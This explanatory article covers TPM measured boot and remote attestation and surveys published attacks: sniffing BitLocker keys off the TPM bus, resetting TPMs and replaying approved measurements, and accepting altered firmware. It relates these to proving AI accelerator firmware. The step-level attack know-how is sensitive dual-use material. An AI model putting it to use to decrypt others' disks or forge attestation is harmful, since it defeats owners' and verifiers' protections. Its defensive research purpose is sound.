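# Attacks on TPMs and firmware TPMs, and what they show about proving which firmware an AI accelerator runs

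## How measured boot and remote attestation work

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security component in most modern PCs and servers. It holds cryptographic keys, records the software that the computer loads as it starts, and signs reports of that record for other parties. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, publishes the TPM specification, the *TPM 2.0 Library*, and released version 185 in March 2026. An earlier version has been an international standard, ISO/IEC 11889, since 2015.

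Most people who own a TPM use it, without knowing, to unlock an encrypted disk. Its other main use is remote attestation, which means proving to a distant party, with a signed report, what firmware or software a device has loaded. Firmware is the low-level software that runs before or beneath any operating system. AI accelerators, the chips on which companies train and run large AI models, also have firmware and report it in much the same way. Researchers have publicly attacked TPMs for years, so TPMs are a good place to learn how far such a report can serve as proof.

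### One start-up, step by step

In measured boot, each piece of code that starts a computer hashes the next piece and records the hash in the TPM before running that piece. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length (32 bytes for the commonly used SHA-256), and even a small change to the file produces a completely different value. The hash of a component is called its measurement.

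When the power comes on, the processor fetches its first instruction from a fixed address. *Measured Boot*, part of the documentation for the open-source firmware project coreboot, describes an initial boot block at that address. The block runs once per power cycle. It hashes itself, then the next block, and only then passes control on. According to D'Onghia and Lioy's *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026), this first code usually sits in read-only memory, and nobody can change it after manufacture.

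From there the machine measures each stage up to the operating system and records the results in the TPM's Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). According to TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, which documents a widely used body of PC firmware code, PCR 0 covers the mainboard's own firmware, PCR 1 its settings, PCR 2 further drivers, PCR 4 the boot manager, and PCR 7 the policy and keys of Secure Boot. The boot loader then measures the operating system into PCR 8 and starts it. In *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, a guide from the Internet Engineering Task Force, Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay explain that separate registers let an administrator update one class of software without changing the value for the others. They also note that PCR 2 covers code that add-in cards supply and the main processor executes. It does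 not cover the firmware that a card such as an accelerator runs on its own chips, which needs a separate report.

No command writes a chosen value into these registers. Software can only extend them, and Osborn and Challener (2013) give the rule: the TPM joins the new measurement to the end of the old PCR value, hashes the two together, and stores the result. In symbols, with || for joining end to end,

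new = H(old || measurement)

The registers that record the start-up begin at zero and return to zero only when the TPM resets.

This example uses small numbers because real values are too long to follow by eye. The register holds two digits, and H is the remainder after division by 97. The correct firmware has the measurement 41, and the correct boot loader has 17. The register starts at 00.

| Start-up | After the first extension | After the second extension |
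|---|---|---|
| Firmware (41), then loader (17) | 0041 → 41 | 4117 → 43 |
| Altered firmware (42), then loader (17) | 0042 → 42 | 4217 → 46 |
| Loader (17), then firmware (41) | 0017 → 17 | 1741 → 92 |

The correct sequence ends at 43. With altered firmware, it ends at 46 even though the loader after it is genuine, because the first result feeds into the second. The same two components in the wrong order give 92.

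The toy hash can be cheated, which shows what the real hash function has to prevent. Suppose the altered firmware is malicious. Its own measurement, 42, is already in the register, since the boot block measured it before running it. But the firmware now decides what to extend next. If it sends the made-up measurement 14 in place of the loader's, the toy hash turns 4214 into 43, the correct final value. With SHA-256, nobody knows how to find such a number. Osborn and Challener treat the hash as a one-to-one function, so that a PCR value stands for one unique sequence of extensions. No function that reduces files of any size to 32 bytes can be one-to-one, so the scheme relies instead on nobody being able to find two inputs with the same output. Researchers have produced such pairs for SHA-1, the only hash in the older TPM 1.2, which is why Fedorkow and colleagues recommend TPM 2.0.

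Measured boot records what ran so that another party can judge it. As D'Onghia and Lioy stress, it does not stop the machine from booting. Secure Boot, which most PCs also have, does: each stage checks the manufacturer's signature on the next and halts the machine if the check fails. Keeping a record can be an advantage when signed code turns out to be vulnerable. *Peacock* (Cochavi Gorelik, Fadlon and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for monitoring PC firmware, cites the BlackLotus malware, which got past Secure Boot by using a vulnerable boot loader with a genuine signature. A measurement would at least identify the loader's version, and a party with an up-to-date list could reject it.

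The boot block, the first link in the chain, measures itself, but a tampered boot block could send the TPM the hash of the original. Fedorkow and colleagues acknowledge that no measurement can verify the code that takes the first measurement, and that if this code is untrustworthy, the whole chain is in doubt. Such a component is called a root of trust, and it is assumed to behave correctly because nothing beneath it checks it. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework* (2025) therefore requires an outside party, in practice usually the manufacturer, to vouch for it.

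The TPM cannot help either, because it is passive. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's general model of attestation, that a TPM collects nothing itself and depends on another component to send it values. If that component sends a false hash, the TPM stores it and will later sign it with a valid signature.

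### Sealing and quotes

The PCR values have two uses. The first is sealing, which takes place within the machine and means encrypting a secret so that the TPM releases it only under stated conditions. To seal a disk key, software on a computer in a good state sends the TPM the key and the PCR values required for its release. The TPM encrypts the key with its own storage key and returns the encrypted package, which is normally kept on the ordinary disk because a TPM has little memory. At the next start, the software loads the package back into the TPM, which decrypts the key only if the current PCRs match the required values. Changing the boot loader changes PCR 4, so a disk key sealed to PCR 4 stays locked. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Microsoft Windows, uses sealing by default.

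The conditions can include a PIN, which can be short because the TPM counts wrong guesses and slows further attempts. After 32 failures, Windows allows one attempt every ten minutes, so trying every six-digit PIN would take about 19 years. A short PIN would be worthless as an ordinary encryption password, because a computer can try every possibility in moments. The TPM's protection depends on the counter keeping its value when the power is off.

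The Trusted Computing Group classes sealing as implicit attestation. If the machine can use the sealed secret, it must have started correctly, so it doesn't need to send a report.

Explicit attestation uses a quote, which is a signed report of PCR values. The verifier, the party checking the device, sends the device a new random number called a nonce. The TPM signs the nonce together with a hash of the PCR values the verifier asked for. Because the nonce is new, an attacker cannot replay a quote that the machine produced before it was compromised.

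A verifier can learn very little from PCR values alone, because a single register may combine dozens or even thousands of measurements, and nobody can reverse the hash to recover them. The device therefore also sends an event log, which lists what it measured and in what order. The verifier applies the extension rule to each entry in turn and checks whether the result equals the signed value. An edited log would produce a different result, so the log needs no protection of its own.

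The nonce proves that the TPM made the signature after the verifier chose the number, but not that the measurements are recent. Birkholz and colleagues note that a value may date from long before the signature. A server that started in January will give a freshly signed quote in June, but the PCRs that record its start-up will still describe January. If an intruder took over the running system in March through a flaw in approved software, those registers may not show it. Detecting that would require continuous attestation of running memory, which Fedorkow and colleagues leave out of their scheme because it makes the problem considerably larger and researchers are still working on it.

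### From the manufacturer's certificate to the quote

Anyone can generate a key and sign a list of hashes with it, so the signature on a quote is evidence only if the verifier knows that the key belongs to a genuine TPM in the right machine.

Each TPM has a unique endorsement key, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the public half. The verifier traces that certificate back to a manufacturer root certificate it already trusts, which shows that the TPM is genuine. But Cochavi Gorelik and colleagues note that the endorsement key cannot sign quotes. The TPM has to generate a second key, the attestation key, to sign them, and the verifier needs evidence that both keys belong to the same TPM.

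The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) treats an encrypted challenge as the likely way to link an attestation key to a TPM's endorsement key. The verifier, or an authority acting for it, ties a random secret to the attestation key and encrypts it to the public endorsement key. Only the TPM with the matching private key can decrypt the challenge, and a properly working TPM will release the secret only if it also holds that attestation key. The return of the correct secret completes the chain from the manufacturer, through the endorsement key and the attestation key, to the quote.

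Makers of network equipment can instead certify the attestation key in the factory. In the scheme that Fedorkow and colleagues describe, a router ships with one certificate for its identity key and another for its attestation key, both from the same manufacturer and with the same serial number. Without matching certificates, a compromised router with a valid identity could request a quote from a healthy router and present it as its own. The attestation key is also a restricted key, which signs only quotes from the TPM, so malicious software cannot write a false report and get it signed.

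Put together, a careful verifier has to check the following:

1. The certificates lead from the attestation key, directly or through the endorsement key, to a manufacturer that the verifier trusts, and nobody has revoked any of them.
2. The attestation key belongs to the device in question and not to some other genuine device.
3. The signature on the quote is correct.
4. The quote contains the verifier's own nonce, and it arrived within the time allowed.
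5. The event log, run through the extension rule, gives the signed PCR values.
6. The measurements in the log match reference values, the known-good hashes that the firmware's supplier publishes and signs, and the verifier's policy accepts those versions.

Fedorkow and colleagues let the verifier skip the log when the whole PCR value matches a known-good value. They add that a device that passes has loaded known, unaltered software, but that its owner must still decide whether that software was right for the job.

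The verifier runs all six checks on data that the device supplied, so the checks cannot detect a fault in whatever produced the data. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a design for verifier software, assumes that nobody can manipulate the attesting hardware into signing false measurements. That is a reasonable assumption for a verifier's designer, but much of the research on TPM attacks has tried to disprove it.

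### Discrete and firmware TPMs

The TPM standard defines the commands a TPM accepts but not its physical form. A discrete TPM is a separate chip, connected to the processor by wires on the mainboard. A firmware TPM is a program that runs on a small security processor inside the main processor or chipset. Intel uses its Management Engine for this, and AMD uses the AMD Secure Processor. Both kinds of TPM give software the same functions, but someone with physical access to the machine finds different hardware.

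| | Discrete TPM | Firmware TPM |
|---|---|---|
| Where the code runs | On its own chip | On a security processor inside the main processor or chipset |
| Where the non-volatile state lies | In memory inside that chip | On AMD systems, in encrypted form on the mainboard's flash chip, next to the PC's firmware |
| Which wires are exposed | The bus between TPM and processor | The lines to the flash chip and the processor's power supply |

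The non-volatile state is everything the TPM must keep while the power is off: keys, the seeds it derives other keys from, and counters such as the one for wrong PINs. A discrete TPM protects this state with some tamper resistance, and specialists have generally regarded it as the more secure kind. Its weak point is the bus, where secrets the TPM releases may travel unencrypted.

A firmware TPM has no such bus. To listen in on it, an attacker would have to probe the inside of the processor, which is expensive and difficult. But a flaw in the security processor that runs the TPM exposes it and everything else that depends on that processor. The TPM's state is also stored outside the processor package, in a flash chip. On AMD systems, the keys that protect this state are derived from a secret unique to each processor, so a copy of the flash chip is unreadable by itself, but encryption does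 not stop an attacker from copying the contents and writing them back later.

Firmware TPMs are now very common, partly because they cost a PC maker almost nothing extra and Windows 11 requires a TPM 2.0. TPMs are used to prove which firmware a computer runs, but even discrete TPMs contain firmware of their own. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices*, users could only assume that a TPM was running the expected firmware until the Trusted Computing Group added firmware-limited objects, a feature that lets them verify it cryptographically.

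### Who attacks, and from where

Whether an attack matters depends a good deal on who can carry it out, and the attackers in the published work fall into three groups.

The first is software on the machine. The attacker has taken over the operating system, perhaps remotely, and can send the TPM any command that the system could. The TPM should withstand this, because malware can extend further values into the PCRs but cannot undo the ones that record the start-up or read the private keys. Fedorkow and colleagues call this the "Lying Endpoint" problem, and they explicitly require their scheme to solve it.

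The next attacker is a stranger with brief physical access, such as a laptop thief or someone alone with the laptop in a hotel room for an evening. This attacker can open the case, attach probes and copy the contents of chips, but has only one machine to work on and may have to return it in working order. They usually want the data on the disk. Here the owner is the victim, and the TPM is meant to protect the owner.

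In the third position the owner is the attacker. An owner has unlimited time, can buy laboratory equipment, and can ruin ten identical machines to learn how to open the eleventh. This hardly matters for disk encryption, since owners have no need to steal their own files. It can be the central case for remote attestation, because the verifier often needs to know whether the owner is telling the truth. The standards differ on this. Fedorkow and colleagues advise the owner to protect the device physically, because a thief who moved a genuine TPM into a counterfeit device could make the counterfeit indistinguishable from the real thing. That advice assumes the owner wants honest reports. Birkholz and colleagues, who consider a wider range of uses, say that in many cases the owner must be unable to extract the keys, for example when a manufacturer hides a machine-learning model from the customer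 who bought the device. They also note that protection ranges from ordinary separation between programs to special hardware that resists attackers who open the chip or disturb its power supply. Only the upper end of that range is meant for a hostile owner. An AI accelerator in the data centre of a company under inspection would always be in the owner's possession, so results from the third position are the most relevant to it.

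### Four things that an attack can break

Attacks on TPMs use very different techniques, but they all break one or more of the same four things. Whether a result about laptops is relevant to attestation depends on which of the four the attack breaks.

1. The secret in transit. A sealed key is safe while it stays in the TPM, but the TPM has to hand it over for the computer to use it. An attacker who reads it on the way can open that disk. The same attacker still cannot forge a quote, because the attestation key never makes the journey.

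2. The truth of the measurements. Here the TPM works as designed and its keys remain secret, but the PCRs do not describe what actually ran. The verifier receives a valid signature on a false record. Sealing fails too, since the TPM releases its secrets to the wrong software.

3. The secrecy of the signing key. Whoever has a copy of a private attestation key can write any quote they like, on any computer, with whatever PCR values and nonce the verifier expects. A copy of the endorsement key is nearly as good: its holder can answer the encrypted challenge and so get a home-made attestation key accepted. Every signature will check out until somebody notices the leak and revokes the certificate.

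4. The freshness of stored state. Keys and counters can be genuine and out of date. If an attacker can put back yesterday's copy of a TPM's memory, the count of wrong PINs goes back to yesterday's figure as well, and the guessing can start again. Engineers call this a rollback, and the term also covers making a device accept an old version of its firmware, with a genuine signature and a flaw that the maker has since repaired. The verifier's nonce is no defence against either, since it shows only that the signature is new.

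## Reading disk keys off the wires of a discrete TPM

Anyone who records the signals on the wires between a discrete TPM and the processor can copy the secrets the TPM releases. Researchers have decrypted laptops this way since at least 2019. The attack works even when the TPM behaves as specified.

### BitLocker's chain of keys

BitLocker encrypts the contents of a disk with a disk key, which Microsoft calls the full volume encryption key. It encrypts the disk key with a second key, the volume master key, and stores the result on the disk. One or more "protectors" guard the volume master key, and any one of them is enough to recover it. A standard installation has two protectors, the TPM and a recovery key that the owner keeps for emergencies. Because of the middle layer, if a protector leaks, Windows can create a new volume master key and re-encrypt only the disk key rather than the whole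 disk (Nurmi, 2020).

The TPM therefore seals the volume master key. In the default setting, called TPM-only, the machine starts, the TPM finds the expected PCR values and releases the key, and Windows shows its login screen, all without any action by the user. According to Microsoft's *BitLocker drive encryption in Windows 11 for OEMs*, Windows 11 encrypts the internal drives of suitable computers automatically, so many people use BitLocker without choosing it.

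TPM-only mode stops the obvious attacks. A thief who moves the disk to another computer finds only encrypted data. Starting the stolen laptop with a different operating system and asking the TPM for the key also fails. Microsoft's *BitLocker countermeasures* explains that Windows seals the key on the condition that PCR 11 is zero. The Windows boot manager changes PCR 11 before it hands control to any operating system, so the condition no longer holds when the thief's software runs.

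A thief who starts the laptop without changing anything gets further. The laptop starts in its approved state, so the PCRs are correct and the TPM releases the volume master key. The processor needs this key to decrypt the disk, and by default the key crosses the mainboard to the processor unencrypted. This happens at every normal start, before anyone has typed a Windows password. Wetzels (2022), in *TPM Sniffing Attacks Against Non-Bitlocker Targets*, regards the exposure as inherent in the design of discrete TPMs and notes that PCR measurements are irrelevant to it.

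### Recording the key

Pulse Security's *Extracting BitLocker keys from a TPM* (2019) describes two successful attempts by Denis Andzakovic to read a disk key. Hector Martin had already read one from a machine with the older TPM 1.2, and Andzakovic wanted to know whether cheaper equipment would work and whether TPM 2.0 protected the key any better. He first attached a logic analyser, which records the voltage on several wires at once, to an unused connector on the mainboard of an HP laptop with a TPM 1.2. The analyser was barely adequate, but the recording contained the complete volume master key.

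The second target was a Microsoft Surface Pro 3 with a TPM 2.0. This time Andzakovic soldered wires directly to the TPM and used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure, on a board that cost about NZ$40. Opening the tablet damaged its screen, which was already faulty. Andzakovic recovered the key as before, then used free software to decrypt a copy of the disk with it.

Both machines connected the TPM through an old type of bus, LPC. Many later laptops use SPI instead. In December 2020, Nurmi, of the security company WithSecure, published an attack on SPI after finding no earlier public research. Nurmi attacked a Dell Latitude E5470, a business laptop whose TPM is a tiny package without legs, so attaching anything to it would have required soldering.

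Nurmi read the key without attaching probes to the TPM. Chips on an SPI bus share clock and data wires, and a separate wire to each chip selects which one responds. A probe on one chip's data pin therefore picks up the traffic of every chip on the bus. On the Dell, the TPM shares its bus with the flash chip that stores the PC's firmware. The flash chip sits under the back cover and is large, with pins spaced widely enough for ordinary clips to grip. Nurmi could attach the probes and record the start-up in under a minute, and estimated that the whole attack needs only a few minutes with the machine. Nurmi also published a program that finds the key in the recording by looking for the recognisable header that BitLocker places in front of it.

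The French site errno.fr describes the same approach on a Lenovo L13, using an analyser that cost under US$100 in 2021. The attack worked, but many recordings were unusable, and decoding took so long that the writer advises employers to pay for better equipment.

*Beating Bitlocker In 43 Seconds* (Fabio, 2024) reports the best-known demonstration, from February 2024, in which a researcher who goes by the name stacksmashing carried out the attack in 43 seconds with less than US$10 of hardware. Microsoft's documentation associates this kind of attack with lengthy access to the machine, and stacksmashing wanted to find out how much time it required. The laptop was an early Lenovo ThinkPad X1 Carbon, about ten years old, on which the manufacturer had left the contacts for an unused connector just under the back cover. Stacksmashing built a small board around a Raspberry Pi Pico, a hobbyist's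 microcontroller, with spring-loaded pins that press onto those contacts.

Within days, the security specialist Stu Kennedy answered readers who supposed that only old laptops were vulnerable by reading the key from a 2023 model, the eleventh generation of the same ThinkPad, running Windows 11. According to Tom's Hardware's *BitLocker key sniffing is still possible on modern Windows 11 laptops*, the work was a little harder, and Kennedy's published instructions covered seven modern laptops. In November 2024 the security company NVISO went back to the Dell E5470, now with Windows 11 Professional, and decrypted it with an analyser costing about €300. NVISO estimated that the attack takes a few hours at most. It chose the old Dell because it judged the TPM arrangement to be the same as in current Dell and HP business laptops. That is weaker evidence about recent machines than Kennedy's test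 of one. Wavestone's *BitLocker Overview* (2026) still lists the attack as a current threat, requiring €140 of equipment.

The equipment was cheap from the beginning, since Andzakovic's FPGA board cost less than NVISO's analyser. Preparation has become easier because others have published the software and, for some models, the places to connect. The 43-second figure excludes this preparation. Wetzels, writing for security testers hired by companies, warns that the useful chips may be under a fan or on the far side of the mainboard, that the bus may be the wrong type, and that a tester who wants to stay undetected has to put everything back in working order. He advises them to practise on the same model first. A thief who keeps the laptop can take more time and does not have to put it back together.

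### What the key is good for

The volume master key is useless without the encrypted disk, so the attacker also has to take or copy the drive. With both, the attacker can read and change everything on it. In 2021 the security firm Dolos Group sniffed the key of a client's laptop that started without user input. According to the web page *tpm sniffing*, secrets on the disk let the testers connect to the client's private network and move from there to other systems.

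In the last step of the attack on the Lenovo L13, the attacker replaced a Windows accessibility program on the disk that anyone can open from the login screen. After putting the drive back, the attacker had a command window with full system rights. The laptop had started normally, so the PCR values had matched and the TPM had released the key again. The PCRs record the start-up, which doesn't involve the altered program. A quote taken at that moment would presumably have matched the approved values, and it would have been true, even though an intruder controlled the machine.

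### A PIN at start-up

Nurmi, NVISO and Microsoft all recommend making the TPM require more than correct PCR values before it releases the disk key. The usual choice is a PIN that the user types before Windows starts. BitLocker can also require a USB stick holding part of the key, either with the PIN or instead of it. If a PIN is set, a thief who doesn't know it cannot get the TPM to release the key by repeatedly switching on the laptop.

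The PIN also changes what crosses the bus when the owner does type it. In *Privescing a Laptop with BitLocker + PIN*, Quéré recorded the traffic of an HP ProBook 4 G1 and found that the TPM returns an encrypted intermediate key instead of the volume master key. Windows decrypts the intermediate key with a key it computes from the PIN by about a million rounds of hashing. The intermediate key then unlocks the volume master key, which is stored on the disk. The PIN never reaches the TPM. Quéré compared recordings made with right and wrong PINs and found that only an authentication code in the request differed, so the computer almost certainly uses the PIN to calculate that code.

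Nurmi had warned that an attacker can still sniff the key by listening when the owner enters the PIN, but Quéré's recordings suggest that someone with the recording and the disk would also need the PIN. The attacker could try PINs on another computer, where the TPM's limit on wrong guesses doesn't apply. Quéré did not try this. For a six-digit PIN, it would mean testing a million candidates at about a million hashes each, or roughly 10<sup>12</sup> hashes, which a modern graphics card can compute in minutes. A long PIN with letters, which Microsoft recommends for protection against skilled attackers, would be much harder to find. The attacker would also have to be listening at the right time. Wetzels suggests hiding a tiny recorder on the mainboard and coming back for it later, but presents this only as a possibility.

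Quéré's attacker was an insider who knew the PIN, so the PIN, which protects a laptop's rightful user against strangers, gave the employer no protection. Employers often give staff laptops without administrator rights, and disk encryption helps enforce that limit, because an employee who could edit the disk from outside Windows could grant themselves any rights they wanted. An employee with the PIN can start the laptop, record the bus traffic, compute the volume master key and then edit the disk to gain those rights. Quéré calls this attack simpler than the one without a PIN, since the bus is quiet until the PIN is entered and the relevant traffic is easy to find. Nurmi points out that a user who knows the recovery key can make the same changes without any probes.

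PINs also have drawbacks. People forget them, and support staff must then supply the recovery key. A computer that restarts overnight for an update waits for someone to type the PIN, which is awkward for unattended machines. Microsoft's Network Unlock avoids this wait by having a server on the company's wired network supply what the user otherwise would. A PIN's protection also depends on the TPM's count of wrong guesses, and later sections describe attacks on firmware TPMs that bypass this count.

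### Encrypting the traffic

TPM 2.0 can already encrypt the disk key before sending it over the bus, using a feature the specification calls parameter encryption. To set up an encrypted session, the software chooses a random number, encrypts it with a public key whose private half is inside the TPM, and sends it to the TPM. Both sides derive the same session key from that number. When the software asks for a sealed secret, such as the disk key, the TPM encrypts it with the session key before sending it. Someone listening on the bus can record the whole exchange but can't decrypt the random number or the secret.

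The scheme's weak point is that the software has to know that the public key belongs to the TPM. An attacker who can alter the traffic as well as record it could substitute a different key and read everything. Wetzels, following the researcher Trammell Hudson, describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because the processor would need a secure place to keep a secret in order to recognise its TPM, and the TPM was added to provide that place. The Trusted Computing Group's *CPU to TPM Bus Protection Guidance* (2023) says that the TPM's own features are enough against passive listeners but not against active attackers. It proposes giving each computer its own secret, for example inside the processor, and having the firmware check the certificate of the TPM's endorsement key. Encrypting the traffic is still worthwhile without these measures, since every demonstration above was passive and a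 properly used session would have stopped all of them.

Windows does not use the feature for BitLocker. Pulse Security reported this in 2019, Nurmi in 2020 and NVISO in November 2024, and it still seems to be true in late 2026. In February 2026, Wavestone described the volume master key crossing the bus in readable form. *Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, November 2026), a study mainly of firmware TPMs, still lists passive sniffing as a weakness of discrete ones.

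Linux has been no better for most of this time. When Wetzels compared BitLocker with five Linux tools for unlocking disks with a TPM in 2022, none of them encrypted the traffic, and only one, safeboot, required a PIN or other extra factor by default. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *TPM Security*, the kernel now encrypts the secrets involved whenever it seals or unseals a key itself. Separate programs that use the TPM still have to set up their own protection.

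Computer makers can also encrypt the link without waiting for Microsoft. In March 2026 HP (2026) announced TPM Guard, which uses hardware and firmware to encrypt all traffic between the TPM and the processor. It also ties the two together, so the TPM stops working if moved to another machine. HP said the attack it was meant to stop takes under a minute with US$20 of hardware. HP had a commercial interest in saying so, but its figures are close to those that stacksmashing had shown two years earlier. ITPro's *It’s not a good look for the PC ecosystem as a whole* reported that existing models would get TPM Guard as a firmware update in July 2026. HP has also offered the design to the Trusted Computing Group, and its security chief for PCs, Ian Pratt, expected a common standard to take a couple of years. Until then, most laptops with a discrete TPM and no PIN will remain open to sniffing.

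### Moving the TPM into the processor

The simplest defense is a firmware TPM, which has no external bus to tap. Nobody has sniffed a BitLocker key from one in this way. Wetzels recommends firmware TPMs for this reason, and errno.fr lists two remedies, a firmware TPM or a discrete TPM with a PIN or passphrase.

Discrete TPMs persist in expensive business laptops, which are the most likely to hold data worth stealing. Werling and colleagues suggest that buyers may prefer them because they are nominally more secure or because regulations favour them. Quéré at first thought that the ProBook had no discrete TPM, then removed the mainboard and found one on the back. The TPM shared a bus with a flash chip on the front, so its hidden position gave no protection.

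Microsoft's Pluton security processor, which chip makers build into their own processors, can also serve as a TPM. Microsoft requires Pluton in laptops sold under its Copilot+ label. In July 2026, however, Microsoft added a notice to its documentation that Pluton's TPM function was being phased out on AMD and Qualcomm chips. Those computers go back to the chip maker's firmware TPM or to a discrete one.

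Even without a bus to read, an attacker could still get the volume master key from the computer's memory. When Andzakovic reported the Surface attack, Microsoft replied that some firmware TPMs resist it, but that an attacker could target memory instead, for example by freezing the memory chips so that they hold their contents for a while without power. After a TPM-only start, the key is in memory whatever kind of TPM released it.

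### Microsoft's two attackers

In the same reply, Microsoft said that it knew of the behaviour, planned no further action, and had told concerned customers years earlier to set up pre-boot authentication. It does not consider sniffing a defect, because it designed the default setting to protect against a different kind of attacker.

*BitLocker countermeasures* distinguishes two kinds of attacker. The "attacker of opportunity" has little skill or limited physical access, and uses neither destructive methods nor sophisticated equipment. TPM-only protection is meant to stop this attacker. The second kind has skill and plenty of time, has picked the target, and is prepared to open the case and solder. Microsoft concedes that a skilled attacker can get past TPM-only protection at reasonable cost. Against this attacker it recommends a PIN, preferably with letters as well as digits, and shutting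 the laptop down or hibernating it rather than letting it sleep, which leaves the keys in memory.

The distinction is sensible, but the sniffing results have weakened it. Stacksmashing's attack required neither lengthy access nor soldering, at least on a laptop with convenient contacts, and Kennedy's instructions have since reduced the skill needed for anyone who can follow them. Pratt told ITPro that a course at Black Hat, a large security conference, taught people sniffing, including how to disable the switch that some HP laptops use to detect when the cover is removed.

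Pratt also argues that a stolen laptop can end up with skilled attackers. The thief who takes a bag from a train is usually an opportunist, but something in the bag often identifies the owner's employer, and the thief can sell the laptop to criminals who know how to use what is on it and have as much time as they need. Pratt has a product to sell and gave no figures for how often this happens. But the argument holds without them, because the default setting has to protect the data against everyone who handles the laptop after the thief.

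### What a listener cannot learn

Quéré's recording of the traffic between the HP ProBook and its TPM during an unlock includes one of the TPM's public keys, an encrypted key that the TPM loads, some random numbers, a hash of the expected PCR values and the sealed secret that the TPM releases. It does not include the private keys that the TPM uses for this work. According to the Trusted Computing Group, the key that encrypts a sealed secret exists only inside the TPM's protected boundary.

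The endorsement key and the attestation key also stay inside the TPM. Someone listening while the TPM produces a quote can copy the nonce and the signature, but the next verifier will send a different nonce. So although passive listening can let an attacker decrypt a disk, it is not enough by itself to forge a quote for that machine or any other.

This protection covers keys that the TPM generates itself. A key created elsewhere has to travel over the bus to reach the TPM. Wetzels gives the example of Windows 10 IoT Core, a version of Windows for small connected devices, which stores in the TPM a secret that it shares with Microsoft's cloud service. Anyone listening on the bus during setup could read the secret, though Wetzels does not find that very troubling. The access tokens that the device later obtains with the secret are also readable on the bus.

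The measurements reach the TPM over the same wires. An attacker gains little by reading them, since the event log lists them anyway, but an attacker who can block or replace them can change what the TPM will sign.

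## Valid signatures on false or misleading boot reports

A TPM's signature on a quote proves that its PCRs held certain values when it signed, but not that those values describe the software on the machine the verifier is asking about. Without learning any of the TPM's keys, an attacker can mislead the verifier by putting false values into the PCRs, passing off another machine's quote as their own machine's, or starting an old program that the policy still approves.

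### Three conditions for a true record

*OSLO* (Kauer, 2007) gives three conditions for relying on a chain of hashes. The code that takes the first measurement must be trustworthy and impossible to replace. The PCRs must not reset unless trusted code then takes control. Every program must be hashed before it runs, so that the chain has no gaps. Kauer examined real machines and found violations of all three conditions.

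The gaps were in the boot loaders. IBM Japan's version of the GRUB boot loader, adapted for measured boot, read the operating system's kernel twice, first to load it and then to hash it. An attacker who controlled the disk or network that supplied the kernel could provide malicious code for the first read and the genuine file for the second. Another boot loader, TrustedGRUB, never recorded its own hash when it started from a hard disk, so the PCR meant to hold that hash stayed at zero.

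The first link in the chain of trust was also weak, because the normal update procedure on an HP nx6325, then a recent business laptop, accepted an altered firmware image. Kauer changed one bit in the part of the firmware that passes commands to the TPM, so that no commands got through, and installed the result. After a restart, all the PCRs still held their starting values, and whatever software ran next could have recorded any sequence of measurements in them.

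### Restarting the TPM without the computer

Kauer's remaining condition, on resets, fails because a discrete TPM receives the restart signal over a wire on the mainboard. If an attacker sends that signal to the TPM alone, the TPM's registers are cleared while the computer keeps running the attacker's software. The attacker then extends the registers with the hashes of an approved start-up, in the right order.

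In the small-number example from the first section, a computer with altered firmware ends with 46 in the register instead of the approved 43. A reset returns the register to 00. The attacker then extends it with 41, which gives 41, and with 17, which gives 43. A stronger hash function would not help, because the attacker doesn't need to find a collision or reverse a hash. The event log of a normal start-up lists the approved values, so the attacker doesn't have to guess them.

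In 2004, Kauer found that software could reset one older chip, a version 1.1 TPM, through a maintenance control setting. Kauer attacked other TPMs, mounted on plug-in boards, by triggering the reset line by hand while the computer ran. This returned the PCRs to their defaults, and Kauer presumed that any TPM would behave similarly. Sparks (2007), in *A Security Assessment of Trusted Platform Modules*, repeated the reset on an IBM NetVista desktop with an Atmel TPM, also version 1.1. Sparks did not carry out a complete attack but argued that one was obviously possible, since other researchers had shown how to record the measurements of a start-up from the bus.

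Eighteen years later, Werling, Zahin and Seifert (2025), in *Not Discrete Enough*, did so on modern hardware. They used Infineon TPM 2.0 chips in two machines, an ASRock B850 desktop board with a plug-in TPM and a Lenovo ThinkPad T480 laptop with a built-in one. They started their own copy of Linux, reset the TPM, replayed the measurements of a Windows start-up and had the TPM unseal BitLocker's volume master key. The log was missing the PCR 7 entry for the certificate that authorised the Windows boot loader, because Linux boot loaders have a different certificate. The researchers worked out how the firmware computes that entry and calculated the value themselves. The attack worked on both machines and took about ten minutes. On the laptop they had to remove only the bottom cover.

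They targeted a disk key and did not send a quote to a verifier. But a TPM signs the same registers that it checks before unsealing, so a quote of those registers would also have shown the approved values.

The defences against sniffing only partly protect against a reset. Werling and colleagues rate bus encryption as ineffective against a reset, because the event log stays readable. Hiding the PCR values would work, but attestation needs them. A PIN again protects the disk key against thieves but not against an owner who knows it. The remaining strong defence on their list is a TPM inside the processor, because such a TPM has no external reset line.

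### Resets by software

An attacker may not need physical access to the machine. In *A Bad Dream*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2018) reset TPMs by putting the computer to sleep. They assumed the attacker had taken over the operating system, perhaps remotely, but could not install altered firmware.

Before a PC goes to sleep and cuts power to its TPM, the operating system should tell the TPM to save its state. When the PC wakes, the firmware tells the TPM to restore that state. Han and colleagues altered a Linux kernel so that it never sent the save command, which left the TPM with nothing to restore. Under the TPM 1.2 standard, the chip then enters a failure mode and stops working until the computer restarts. Under the 2.0 standard, the chip instead returned an error and waited for another command. The standard called for the firmware to take "corrective action" but did not specify any. The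 attacker's software could therefore start the TPM afresh and replay the approved hashes, which an altered boot loader had helped to collect from the event log.

The researchers tested eleven configurations. All six with a TPM 2.0, from Intel, Dell, GIGABYTE and ASUS, allowed the reset, and all five with a TPM 1.2 resisted it. A Dell OptiPlex 7040 running the same firmware was vulnerable with a TPM 2.0 but not with a TPM 1.2. On one GIGABYTE board, the reset worked but the replay failed because the log listed two measurements that the firmware had never sent to the TPM. Han and colleagues recommended that the 2.0 standard also require failure mode, and Intel and Dell were preparing firmware patches when the paper came out.

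A follow-up paper, *BitLeaker* (Han, 2019), reported that the flaw affected firmware TPMs as well as discrete ones. Unlike this flaw, the other resets described here depend on a signal or power from outside the processor.

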